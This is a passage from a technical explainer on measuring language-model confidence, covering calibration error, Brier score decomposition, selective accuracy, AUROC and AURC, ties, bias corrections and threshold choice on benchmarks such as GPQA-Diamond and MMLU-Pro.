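Equal-count bins are the main alternative to equal-width ones. The evaluator sorts the answers by confidence and puts the same number in each bin, so no bin is nearly empty. With two answers per bin, the example has an ECE of 0.151, but this depends on an arbitrary ordering of tied answers. Answers 4 and 5, which both have a confidence of 0.90, fall in different bins, and swapping them raises the ECE to 0.181.

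Binning conventions also vary in smaller ways. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ten equal-width bins plus an eleventh for answers with a confidence of exactly 1. An ECE is hard to interpret or compare with another unless the study specifies its bins.

### Maximum and root-mean-square error

Maximum calibration error is the largest gap between mean confidence and accuracy in any bin. In the example, it is 0.70 because of a single wrong answer. The measure is appealing when one badly calibrated region could do serious harm, but when bins contain few answers, the largest gap is mostly due to chance.

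Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMS error = √( Σ (n_b / N) × (accuracy_b − confidence_b)² )

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins. For the six bins above, the RMS error is 0.361 and the ECE is 0.291.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in many subjects, uses RMS calibration error as its calibration score. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and many contributors, lists an RMS error of 89% for GPT-4o, which got 2.7% of the questions right. GPT-5, the most accurate model in the paper, had an error of 50% and an accuracy of 25.3%. These errors would not be comparable with an ECE from another study even if the questions were the same, because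 RMS error and ECE are different measures.

The bins can also differ. *AugMix* (2019), an image-recognition paper that uses the same kind of score, puts 100 predictions in each bin. That works for a large test set, but GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so it would have at most two bins.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean of the last column in the first table, about 0.181. It runs from 0 to 1, lower is better, and it needs no bins. It also responds to discrimination as well as calibration, which becomes clear when it is split into three parts:

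Brier score = calibration term − resolution + base-rate term

The split groups together answers with the same confidence. Writing A for overall accuracy, the parts are:

- Calibration term: Σ (n_k / N) × (confidence_k − accuracy_k)²
- Resolution: Σ (n_k / N) × (accuracy_k − A)²
- Base-rate term: A × (1 − A)

The calibration term is the square of the RMS error for these groups. Resolution measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and it is higher when accuracy differs more between the groups. The base-rate term depends only on overall accuracy. For the ten answers, the sum is 0.131 − 0.160 + 0.210 = 0.181. The split is exact when all answers in a group have the same confidence and approximate when a bin covers a range of values.

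If the model had instead given every answer a confidence of 0.70, its mean confidence would equal its accuracy, so the ECE would be zero. The calibration term and the resolution would also be zero, leaving a Brier score of 0.21. The original confidences have a poor ECE but a better Brier score than this constant, because they were generally higher on the correct answers.

Ten answers are far too few to estimate the separate parts of the Brier score. A group with one answer always has an accuracy of 0 or 1, which inflates both the calibration term and the resolution term. These errors largely cancel in the total score, so it doesn't have this problem.

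The same pattern appears in real data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three confidence signals on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. Verbalized confidence and a probe on internal activations had nearly equal ECEs (0.033 and 0.034), but the probe had higher resolution (0.052 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.152 against 0.171). Agreement between attempts was less well calibrated than either, but it had the highest resolution (0.064) and the best Brier score (0.147). After recalibration, the verbalized confidences stayed close to the overall accuracy, much like the constant 0.70.

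The base-rate term makes Brier scores hard to compare between models or benchmarks with different accuracy. The term is 0.25 when accuracy is 50% but only 0.09 when accuracy is 10% or 90%. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports an extreme case in which Llama 3 answered 23.1% of four-option questions in Chinese correctly, slightly worse than guessing, with an average confidence of 23.2%. Low confidence on mostly wrong answers produces a good Brier score even though the model showed no ability at the task.

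A model that always stated its own accuracy as its confidence would score the base-rate term, which makes that term a useful reference point. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private four-option questions. It used a baseline of 0.1875, the score for guessing at random with a confidence of 0.25. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 69.4% and scored 0.213, no better than the 0.212 it would have scored with a constant confidence of 0.694. Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 76% and scored 0.103, well below the 0.182 it would have scored with a constant confidence of 0.76.

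Some papers use another version of the Brier score, which sums the squared errors over all answer options and can reach 2. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, list a score of 1.160 for a commercial model that returns a probability for every option. This score must come from the summed version, because the two-outcome version can't exceed 1. The language models in the same table gave a single stated confidence, and their scores appear to use the two-outcome version, so the two sets of scores shouldn't be compared.

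### Why ECE is not a proper scoring rule

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who wants the best expected score can do no better than state the probability it believes. It is strictly proper if any other statement gives a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, which follows from a short calculation. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being correct and the model states a confidence c. The expected squared difference is:

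p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², where p is the true probability that the answer is correct and c is the model's stated confidence. The first term doesn't depend on c, and the second is zero only when c equals p. If p is 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24, while stating 0.9 gives 0.33.

A model can minimise ECE without distinguishing the questions it is likely to get right from the rest. Suppose it can tell that it has a 95% chance of being correct on half the questions and a 45% chance on the other half. Given enough questions, stating those two probabilities gives an ECE of zero, but so does stating 0.70 every time. Training a model to minimise ECE would therefore not reward it for reporting how its confidence differs between questions.

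With few questions, ECE can even favour less informative confidence values. Suppose the model in the example had stated 0.90 for its first three answers, all correct, instead of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.95. Those answers would join the two already at 0.90, one of which was wrong, and raise the accuracy at that confidence level from 50% to 80%. ECE would fall from 0.291 to 0.250, although the model was less confident in three correct answers. The Brier score would rise slightly, from 0.181 to 0.183.

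### Why ECE is too high on small benchmarks

A perfectly calibrated model almost never has a measured ECE of zero. If it gives 20 answers with a confidence of 0.7, it should get 14 right on average, but it may easily get 12 or 16. Either result counts as a gap of 0.1. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance deviations in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

The size of this bias is easy to estimate. In a bin with n answers at confidence c, the accuracy of a perfectly calibrated model has a standard deviation of √(c(1 − c)/n). If the deviations are roughly normal, their average absolute size is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. With M equally filled bins, n is N/M. If confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average of √(c(1 − c)) is π/8, or about 0.39. Putting these together:

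expected ECE ≈ 0.80 × 0.39 × √(M/N) ≈ 0.31 × √(M/N)

The table applies this formula to the three benchmarks and to a sample of 300 questions, the number Pandey and colleagues drew from both BBH and MMLU-Pro. The model is perfectly calibrated in every row.

| Questions | Expected ECE, 10 bins | Expected ECE, 15 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 198 (GPQA-Diamond) | 0.070 | 0.086 |
| 300 (sample) | 0.057 | 0.070 |
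| 6,511 (BBH) | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| 12,032 (MMLU-Pro) | 0.009 | 0.011 |

An ECE of 0.07 would be clear evidence of miscalibration on the whole of MMLU-Pro, but on GPQA-Diamond it could be due to chance. For the ten invented answers, direct calculation gives an expected ECE of 0.243 for a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences, so the measured 0.291 is almost no evidence of miscalibration.

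The bias matters for published rankings. On the 200 questions in *Confidence Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069, GPT-5 had 0.067 at its standard setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.086. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread confidences would have an average ECE of about 0.07 on that many questions, so these results don't show which of the three is better calibrated, or even that any of them is miscalibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is clearly miscalibrated, since its ECE of 0.344 is far above 0.07.

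*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that the bias is larger for better-calibrated models. If a model is overconfident by 0.3 in some bin, chance can make the measured gap larger or smaller, and these effects cancel on average. If the true gap is zero, any chance deviation makes the measured gap larger. According to *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), the size of the bias can differ between models, so it can distort a comparison even when all the models answer the same questions.

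Using fewer bins reduces noise but lets more real errors cancel within each bin. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives limits on the total bias for equal-width and equal-count bins, and the number of bins that minimises it. Roughly, with M bins and N questions, noise grows with √(M/N) and the error hidden inside bins shrinks with 1/M, so the best number of bins grows with the cube root of N. MMLU-Pro has about 60 times as many questions as GPQA-Diamond, which would justify only about four times as many bins.

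The number of bins matters less when the true error is large and fairly uniform. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Llama 3's ECE on questions in languages other than English stayed between 0.228 and 0.233 as the number of bins went from 10 to 25.

### When stated confidences cluster

The calculation above assumes evenly spread confidences, but models' stated confidences are usually far from even. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on general-knowledge, mathematics and common-misconception questions. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of the confidences it gave. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with three small open models on mathematics problems, where fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5.

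Clustering of stated confidences reduces the small-sample bias in ECE, because most bins are empty and the rest hold many answers. A perfectly calibrated model that stated 0.95 on all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions would have an expected ECE of only about 0.012. The evaluator would learn less, though, because the reliability diagram would have only one point.

When a model gives the same confidence on most questions, its ECE may depend almost entirely on that one value. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of Dai and Wang's questions and was right on 79% of those. That 21-point gap contributes about 0.14 to its average ECE of 0.15, so its ECE almost entirely measures overconfidence.

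Clustering also makes ECE more sensitive to the choice of bins. With the same answers and confidences on 1,000 questions from MMLU, GPT-5.2's ECE was 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten equal-count bins. Llama 4 Maverick's ECE was 0.115, 0.145 and 0.078, in the same order. When Dai and Wang asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 instead, the difference in ECE between equal-width and equal-count bins shrank to less than 0.01.

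Equal-count bins can raise the ECE. On social-science labelling tasks, Ibrahim and Zaki found that these bins raised it from 0.073 to 0.123 for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 0.075 to 0.156 for Claude Sonnet 5. How the software handles tied confidence values may explain some of the difference. If it keeps equal values together, it may merge neighbouring values into wide bins where errors cancel. If it splits equal values between bins, it replaces one large bin with several small, noisy ones. For the model that always states 0.95, splitting 198 answers into ten bins would raise the expected ECE from about 0.012 to about 0.04. An evaluator can avoid both problems by giving each common value its own bin.

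*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when most answers are correct. The best model on GPQA-Diamond scores 96.3%, so it could state 100% confidence on every question and still have an ECE of only 0.037. That is about half the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread confidences would get by chance.

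The Brier score does penalize a model for using only a few confidence values. Wang and colleagues use the two-term formula above to derive a lower bound on this penalty. If a model's stated confidence is always at least 0.3 away from the true probability, its expected Brier score is at least 0.09 worse than if it had stated the true probability. A model that rarely states a confidence below 0.8 receives at least this penalty on every question where its true chance of being correct is 50% or less.

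### Error bars and corrections

A bootstrap interval is the easiest way to show how much a score depends on the particular questions. The evaluator draws 198 questions at random from the 198 in GPQA-Diamond, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score. After doing this a few thousand times, the evaluator takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. If the model attempted each question four times, the evaluator should keep each question's four attempts together when drawing, because treating the 792 attempts as independent would make the interval too narrow.

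The bootstrap works well for the Brier score and for signed overconfidence. With a typical standard deviation of about 0.4 per question, the margin of error for overconfidence is about 0.06 on GPQA-Diamond and less than 0.01 on MMLU-Pro. To compare two models, the evaluator should use the same resampled questions for both and compute an interval for the difference.

Bootstrapping ECE is less satisfactory because it doesn't remove the upward bias. Each resample adds more sampling noise, so the resampled values tend to be even higher than the original. ECE also can't be negative, so an interval that excludes zero doesn't prove miscalibration.

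A better check is to simulate a perfectly calibrated model. The evaluator keeps the stated confidences and randomly marks each answer correct with a probability equal to its confidence. Repeating this many times gives the range of ECE values that chance alone would produce with the same confidences and bins. A measured ECE inside that range is compatible with perfect calibration.

Debiased estimators subtract an estimate of the bias from the ECE. To estimate this bias, *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* randomly draws each bin's accuracy from a normal distribution around the measured value and calculates how much this uncertainty inflates the ECE. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the random draws with a faster exact calculation.

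The correction can fail on small benchmarks. It estimates the noise in a bin from accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is zero if the answers in the bin are all correct or all wrong. This is true of five of the six bins in the ten-answer example, so the method would correct only one. The same can happen on GPQA-Diamond when a strong model gets every question in a bin right.

Squared calibration error is easier to correct for bias, because the bias in each bin's squared gap is the variance of that bin's accuracy. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) uses such a correction and builds a confidence interval around the result.

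The sweep method in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* uses the data to choose the number of bins, adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses this method for all its calibration results. In the original comparison, the debiased estimator with equal-count bins had a clearly smaller bias than the sweep method when the model was perfectly calibrated, so the choice between them depends partly on how well calibrated the evaluator expects the model to be.

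Smoothing avoids bins by drawing a continuous curve through the outcomes. In *Confidence Bench*, the smoothed error was 0.059 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.115 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much wider gap than between their ordinary ECEs (0.069 and 0.086). The curve still depends on the amount of smoothing.

None of these corrections makes ECE sensitive to discrimination, so the Brier score should be reported with it. Signed overconfidence is also worth including, because neither ECE nor the Brier score shows whether the confidences are too high or too low.

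### Calibration error and hallucination

The *Humanity's Last Exam* paper described high calibration error as a possible sign of hallucination, the tendency of models to produce plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error "only measures poor post-hoc accuracy probability estimates", meaning how poorly a model estimates, after answering, the chance that it was right.

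Calibration error does not measure how often a model hallucinates. A model that answers every question incorrectly with 0% stated confidence has zero calibration error, even though it hallucinates constantly. If it instead answered every question correctly with the same stated confidence, it would never hallucinate, but its calibration error would be 100%.

Both examples are extreme, but they show that calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from the actual success rate, not how often the model makes false statements. In the first example, a user who reads the 0% knows to ignore the answer, but a user who overlooks it gets a false statement every time. Kalai and colleagues argue that withholding such answers would be better in many applications.

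BBH, GPQA and MMLU-Pro give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that correctly estimates a 30% chance of being right still scores higher on average by answering. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, so answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 90%. This tests whether a model acts on its uncertainty without requiring it to state a number.

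Calibration error can be indirect evidence of confident false statements when accuracy is very low. GPT-4o got 97% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam wrong, so its RMS calibration error of 89% could only come from high confidence in wrong answers. On a benchmark where a model gets 90% right, however, an ECE of 0.1 could come from overconfidence in its wrong answers or too little confidence in its correct ones.

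## Scoring selective accuracy

The accuracy-coverage curve shows selective accuracy, the accuracy on the answers a system keeps, at every possible coverage. The table gives the curve's values for the ten made-up answers from the calibration example above, keeping those with the highest confidence first.

| Answers kept | Coverage | Lowest confidence kept | Correct answers kept | Selective accuracy |
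|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.99 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.95 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.95 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.90 | 3 or 4 | 0.75 or 1.00 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.90 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 60% | 0.80 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 70% | 0.80 | 6 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.70 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.60 | 7 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.50 | 7 | 0.70 |

At 50% coverage, selective accuracy is 0.80, compared with 0.70 for all ten answers. Many papers instead plot a risk-coverage curve, where selective risk is the error rate on the kept answers, or one minus selective accuracy.

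Coverage at a target accuracy is the largest coverage at which selective accuracy reaches the target. Here it is 70% for a target of 0.85, even though selective accuracy is below 0.85 at 50% and 60% coverage. For a target of 0.90, it is 30%.

A better confidence signal can improve accuracy at a fixed coverage and coverage at a fixed accuracy by very different amounts. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares the average log-probability of an answer's tokens with a second step where the model checks its own answer. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the self-check raised accuracy at 80% coverage from 63.1% to 72.9%. It raised coverage at 90% accuracy from 0.9% to 46.3%, because even the answers ranked highest by log-probability had included too many errors to meet that target.

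Accuracy can also fall when only a model's most confident answers are scored. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 92.7% on all questions to 98.7% on the 30% where it was most confident. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 85.3% on all questions to 55.1% on its most confident 30% and 11.3% on its most confident 10%.

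### Areas under the curves

AUROC scores the ranking by comparing each correct answer with each incorrect one. The example has seven correct and three incorrect answers, which form 21 pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the correct answer has the higher confidence and as 0.5 if the two are tied. The incorrect answer at 0.90 has three correct answers above it and one tied with it, which gives 3.5. The one at 0.70 has six above it, and the one at 0.50 has seven. The total is 16.5 out of 21, so the AUROC is about 0.79.

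The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of correct answers kept against the share of incorrect answers kept as the threshold falls. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explained to radiologists why this area equals the probability of ranking a random pair correctly.

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, averages the error rate on the kept answers over all coverages:

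AURC = (1/N) × Σ (errors among the top k answers / k), for k from 1 to N

The AURC for the ten answers is 0.141. A random ranking's AURC would on average equal the overall error rate, 0.30 here. A perfect ranking would place all seven correct answers first, so errors would appear only in the last three steps. Its AURC would be (1/8 + 2/9 + 3/10)/10, or 0.065. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed subtracting this best possible value from the measured AURC to get the excess AURC, which is 0.076 in the example. With many answers and an error rate r, the AURC of a perfect ranking is close to r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

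Several other area-under-the-curve metrics have similar names. *Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) uses AUARC, the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, for which higher is better. This is the same quantity as the mean selective accuracy reported for SELFDOUBT. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes AUGRC, which divides the number of errors among the kept answers by the total number of questions instead of the number kept.

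| Score | What it measures | Better | Ten-answer example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Share of correct-incorrect pairs ranked correctly | Higher | 0.79 |
| AURC | Error rate on kept answers, averaged over coverages | Lower | 0.141 |
| AUARC | Accuracy on kept answers, averaged over coverages | Higher | 0.859 |
| Excess AURC (E-AURC) | AURC minus that of a perfect ranking | Lower | 0.076 |
| NAURC | Excess AURC, rescaled so that a random ranking scores 1 | Lower | 0.32 |
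| AUGRC | Errors kept as a share of all questions, averaged over coverages | Lower | 0.090 |

Papers also report AURC on different scales. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, multiply it by 100, so their 5.29 for Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU is an AURC of 0.0529. Traub and colleagues multiply by 1,000. Some papers compute the area by a different rule or average it over several test sets. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that an AURC computed on pooled test sets can differ appreciably from the mean of the AURCs computed on each set.

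### Ties

In the example, answers 4 and 5 both have a confidence of 0.90, and only answer 4 is correct. Selective accuracy at 40% coverage is therefore 1.00 or 0.75, depending on which the software lists first. The fair value is the average over both orders, 0.875.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) applies this averaging to every group of tied answers when computing AURC. Without it, the example's AURC would be either 0.128 or 0.153, depending on the order of the data file. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes one software implementation that orders tied answers arbitrarily and another that favours signals with large ties at the top.

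AUROC has no such ambiguity if ties count as half, but software that ranks one tied answer above another can shift it. *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score* (2026) shows that the largest possible shift in either direction is half the share of correct-incorrect pairs that are tied. Here one pair in 21 is tied, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.81. The range is much wider if a model gives most answers the same confidence.

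Averaging makes the score reproducible, but it doesn't create a threshold that can separate tied answers. A rule based on confidence alone must keep both answers at 0.90 or neither, so the example allows only coverages of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%. The problem is much worse when stated confidences cluster at a few values. On Dai and Wang's questions, even the strictest threshold would keep 68% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, because they all had a confidence of 100. To be more selective, a system would need a second signal to break the ties. Studies should therefore report how many distinct values a signal takes and which coverages they allow.

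Recalibration that maps higher confidence to strictly higher confidence leaves the ranking unchanged, so it changes neither AUROC nor AURC. But some methods merge neighbouring values. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) found that isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence values to about five.

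### Why accuracy affects some scores

Suppose a signal is either high or low, and is high for 75% of a model's correct answers and 25% of its incorrect ones. Its AUROC is 0.75 regardless of the model's accuracy. The table compares two models with this signal, one that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time.

| Score | 90% accurate model | 60% accurate model |
|---|---|---|
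| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AURC | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Excess AURC | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Share of answers with a high signal | 70% | 55% |
| Accuracy on those answers | 96% | 82% |

AURC is much better for the more accurate model because that model makes fewer errors. Geifman and colleagues intended excess AURC to allow comparisons across problems, but it also differs greatly between the two models. A model can even have a good AURC when its confidence signal is useless. In Shen's experiments, Gemma3-12B was right on 89% of ARC-Challenge questions, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.51. A random ranking at that accuracy would have an AURC of about 0.11, less than half the AURC of the 60% accurate model, whose signal is useful.

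AUROC is the right score for measuring how well a signal ranks a model's answers, while AURC is better for choosing between complete systems, where the model's accuracy should also count. If human reviewers can take only 20% of the questions, the relevant score is selective accuracy at 80% coverage. If the system has a maximum error rate, the relevant score is coverage at the corresponding accuracy.

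AUROC and AURC can order two confidence signals differently, even when both signals rank the same answers. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, at equal accuracy, one signal is at least as good everywhere on the receiver operating characteristic curve exactly when it is at least as good everywhere on the risk-coverage curve. The two areas can give different orderings when the curves cross, because AURC gives much more weight to errors near the top of the ranking. An error ranked first counts in the error rate at every coverage, while one ranked last counts only at full coverage.

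On GPQA-Diamond, a single wrong answer at the top of the ranking adds about 0.030 to the AURC. By comparison, a model with ten wrong answers would have an average AURC of about 0.05 if its answers were ranked at random. Traub and colleagues found a case in image recognition where a method scored better on AURC than another with higher accuracy and higher AUROC, because the other method made a few confident errors. Many of the most confident errors were on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, so AURC may amplify mistakes in the answer key. Weighting confident errors this heavily is reasonable if a system will answer only the few per cent of questions it is most confident about, but most systems aim for higher coverage.

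### Error bars

The precision of AUROC depends mainly on the smaller of the two groups, correct or incorrect. Hanley and McNeil's formula for its standard error is:

SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₂) )

A is the AUROC, n₁ is the size of the group that should rank high, and n₂ is the size of the group that should rank low. Q₁ is the probability that two random members of the first group both rank above a random member of the second, and Q₂ is the probability that a random member of the first group ranks above two random members of the second. Evaluators usually approximate these as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

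A model that answers 188 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions correctly makes only ten errors. If its AUROC is 0.75, the standard error is 0.065 when the evaluator uses the correct answers as the first group, and 0.091 when the evaluator reverses the signal and puts the incorrect answers first. The results differ because the approximation used to calculate the standard error assumes a particular, asymmetric shape for the signal's distribution. Either way, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to about 0.9, so the signal could be anything from weak to very good.

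More errors would make the estimate more precise. A medical study, *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, planned for the same AUROC with 193 patients, nearly as many as there are questions in GPQA-Diamond. Its smaller group had 41 members instead of ten, and the standard error was 0.047. On all of MMLU-Pro, the standard error for a model with 90% accuracy would be below 0.01.

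Bootstrap intervals also work for AUROC and AURC, without assuming a shape for the distribution. With only ten errors, however, resampling can't show kinds of error that didn't occur on the benchmark.

A selective accuracy of 100% is weak evidence of a low error rate unless the kept set is large. If a signal keeps 100 answers and all are correct, the true error rate could still be about 3%, because a system with that error rate would get all 100 right about 5% of the time. If it keeps only 50 answers and all are correct, the corresponding error rate is about 6%.

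### Choosing a threshold

Suppose an evaluator wants the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of the kept answers are correct. With 100 kept answers, chance moves the measured accuracy by about three percentage points in either direction, so a threshold with a true accuracy of 88% can easily pass and one with 91% can easily fail. The search tends to pick thresholds whose measured accuracy is high by chance, so accuracy measured on the questions used to choose the threshold is too high on average.

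Trying several signals and reporting the best one can also inflate selective accuracy. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and an evaluator tests ten independent signals, none of which predicts whether an answer is correct. For each signal, the chance that the ten answers it ranks highest are all correct is about 11%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten signals is 68%, and the evaluator could then report 100% selective accuracy for a signal that has no value on new questions.

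A held-out split avoids this. The evaluator chooses the signal and threshold on one part of the questions, fixes them, and measures accuracy and coverage on another part. A method with fitted parameters also needs a separate set of questions for fitting. Eusebi and colleagues used 65% of each dataset to train their probe, 15% to choose its settings and 20% for the final test. If the model attempts each question several times, all attempts at the same question must stay in one part.

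Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how improbable an answer is under a second model, and suggest using this to abstain without labelled data. A system can use this signal to withhold the least probable 20% of answers, but setting a threshold with a known error rate requires answers marked right or wrong, to measure how many of the remaining answers are wrong.

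The held-out test gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, but it may show that the system misses its target. A more cautious method accepts a threshold only if the upper confidence limit on its error rate is below the target. Shen and Gogulapati both use the Clopper-Pearson limit, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. Because they test many thresholds, they divide the permitted 5% chance of a false guarantee among the thresholds.

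This caution requires a lot of data. Shen tested stated confidence from 11 small models on two benchmarks, using 200 held-out questions per benchmark to choose the threshold. Only three of the 22 model-benchmark combinations qualified for an error rate of at most 20%, and none qualified for 10%. With 20 candidate thresholds, a rule must keep at least 57 answers with no errors to guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, and at least 117 for 5%. Half of GPQA-Diamond is only 99 questions, so even a model that answered them all correctly could not get the 5% guarantee.

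In Gogulapati's results, the target, the guaranteed limit and the measured error rate can differ widely. With 1,000 images for choosing the threshold and a target error rate of 5%, an image classifier using the entropy of its predictions kept 84.8% of the test images and got 2.05% of those wrong. This error rate was well below the target because the method allowed for the chance of an unlucky sample. With only 250 images, no threshold qualified for two of the five signals.

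### Good ranking and poor error control

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, measured ranking and error-rate control separately. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of short-answer questions: TriviaQA (general knowledge) and two medical and biomedical sets. For each set they used 700 questions for training, 150 for choosing thresholds and 150 for testing. Their signals included semantic entropy over ten attempts, a probe trained to predict correctness, and a combination of the two.

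For each target error rate between 5% and 30%, they chose the threshold that kept the most answers without exceeding the target on the 150 threshold questions. They then measured the error rate on the test questions. Their target calibration error (TCE) is the average distance between the measured error rate and the target.

| Model and questions | Signal | AUROC | Excess AURC | TCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
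| Qwen3 4B, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.844 | 0.094 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3 4B, TriviaQA | Entropy and probe | 0.910 | 0.046 | 0.077 |
| Ministral 8B, BioASQ | Semantic entropy | 0.811 | 0.132 | 0.071 |
| Ministral 8B, BioASQ | Entropy and probe | 0.791 | 0.114 | 0.061 |

For Qwen3 4B, adding the probe clearly improved the ranking but made the TCE worse. For Ministral 8B, the combination had a lower AUROC but a better excess AURC and TCE. Neither AUROC nor excess AURC can therefore replace directly checking the error rate at the chosen threshold.

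The individual differences in TCE are not firm evidence, because 150 test questions are too few. If a system keeps 75 answers with a true error rate of exactly 15%, the measured rate will still differ from 15% by about 3 percentage points on average, which alone produces a TCE of about 0.03. In the bootstrap, the TCE of 0.077 had a standard deviation of 0.032, as large as the gap between Qwen3 4B's two signals.

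TCE also penalizes error rates below the target, so a higher value doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers. When no threshold kept any answers, Phillips and colleagues substituted the model's overall error rate, so a system that abstained on every question would score badly even though it gave no wrong answers.

The study's more convincing result is that some signals cannot bring the error rate below a certain level. For Ministral 8B on BioASQ, no entropy-based signal brought the error rate down to 15% except at very low coverage. When Phillips and colleagues set stricter targets, the error rate on the test questions stayed well above them. For Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, many wrong answers and many correct ones had a semantic entropy of zero. No threshold on entropy alone can separate these answers, but the probe gave them different values.

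## How the choice of benchmark changes the scores

The same model can get quite different scores on BBH, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro even if its confidence is equally informative on all three. The benchmarks differ in how often a random guess is right, how hard the questions are and how many kinds of task they mix. They also differ in how many questions current models get wrong, and that number limits how precisely anyone can score a confidence signal.

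### Options and guessing

Suppose a model reliably gets 60% of the questions right and picks at random among the options on the other 40%. Its confidence signal is high on the first group and low on the second. This is the best signal the model could have, because nothing available to it distinguishes lucky guesses from unlucky ones.

Its AUROC is still below 1. A lucky guess is a correct answer with a low signal, so it ties with every incorrect answer, and each tie counts as half. If L is the share of correct answers that are lucky guesses:

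AUROC = 1 − L/2

On four-option questions, the model guesses correctly on a quarter of the 40% it doesn't know, or 10% of all questions. These correct guesses make up 10 of every 70 correct answers, so L is 1/7 and the AUROC is 0.93. The table gives the same calculation for other formats. The Brier scores assume that the model states a confidence of 1 when it knows the answer and the calibrated value when it guesses.

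| Format | Calibrated confidence for a guess | Accuracy | AUROC | Selective accuracy at 80% coverage | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options (such as BBH's yes-or-no questions) | 0.50 | 80% | 0.88 | 88% | 0.100 |
| Four options (GPQA-Diamond) | 0.25 | 70% | 0.93 | 81% | 0.075 |
| Ten options (most of MMLU-Pro) | 0.10 | 64% | 0.97 | 78% | 0.036 |
| Free answer (four BBH files) | Near 0 | 60% | 1.00 | 75% | Near 0 |

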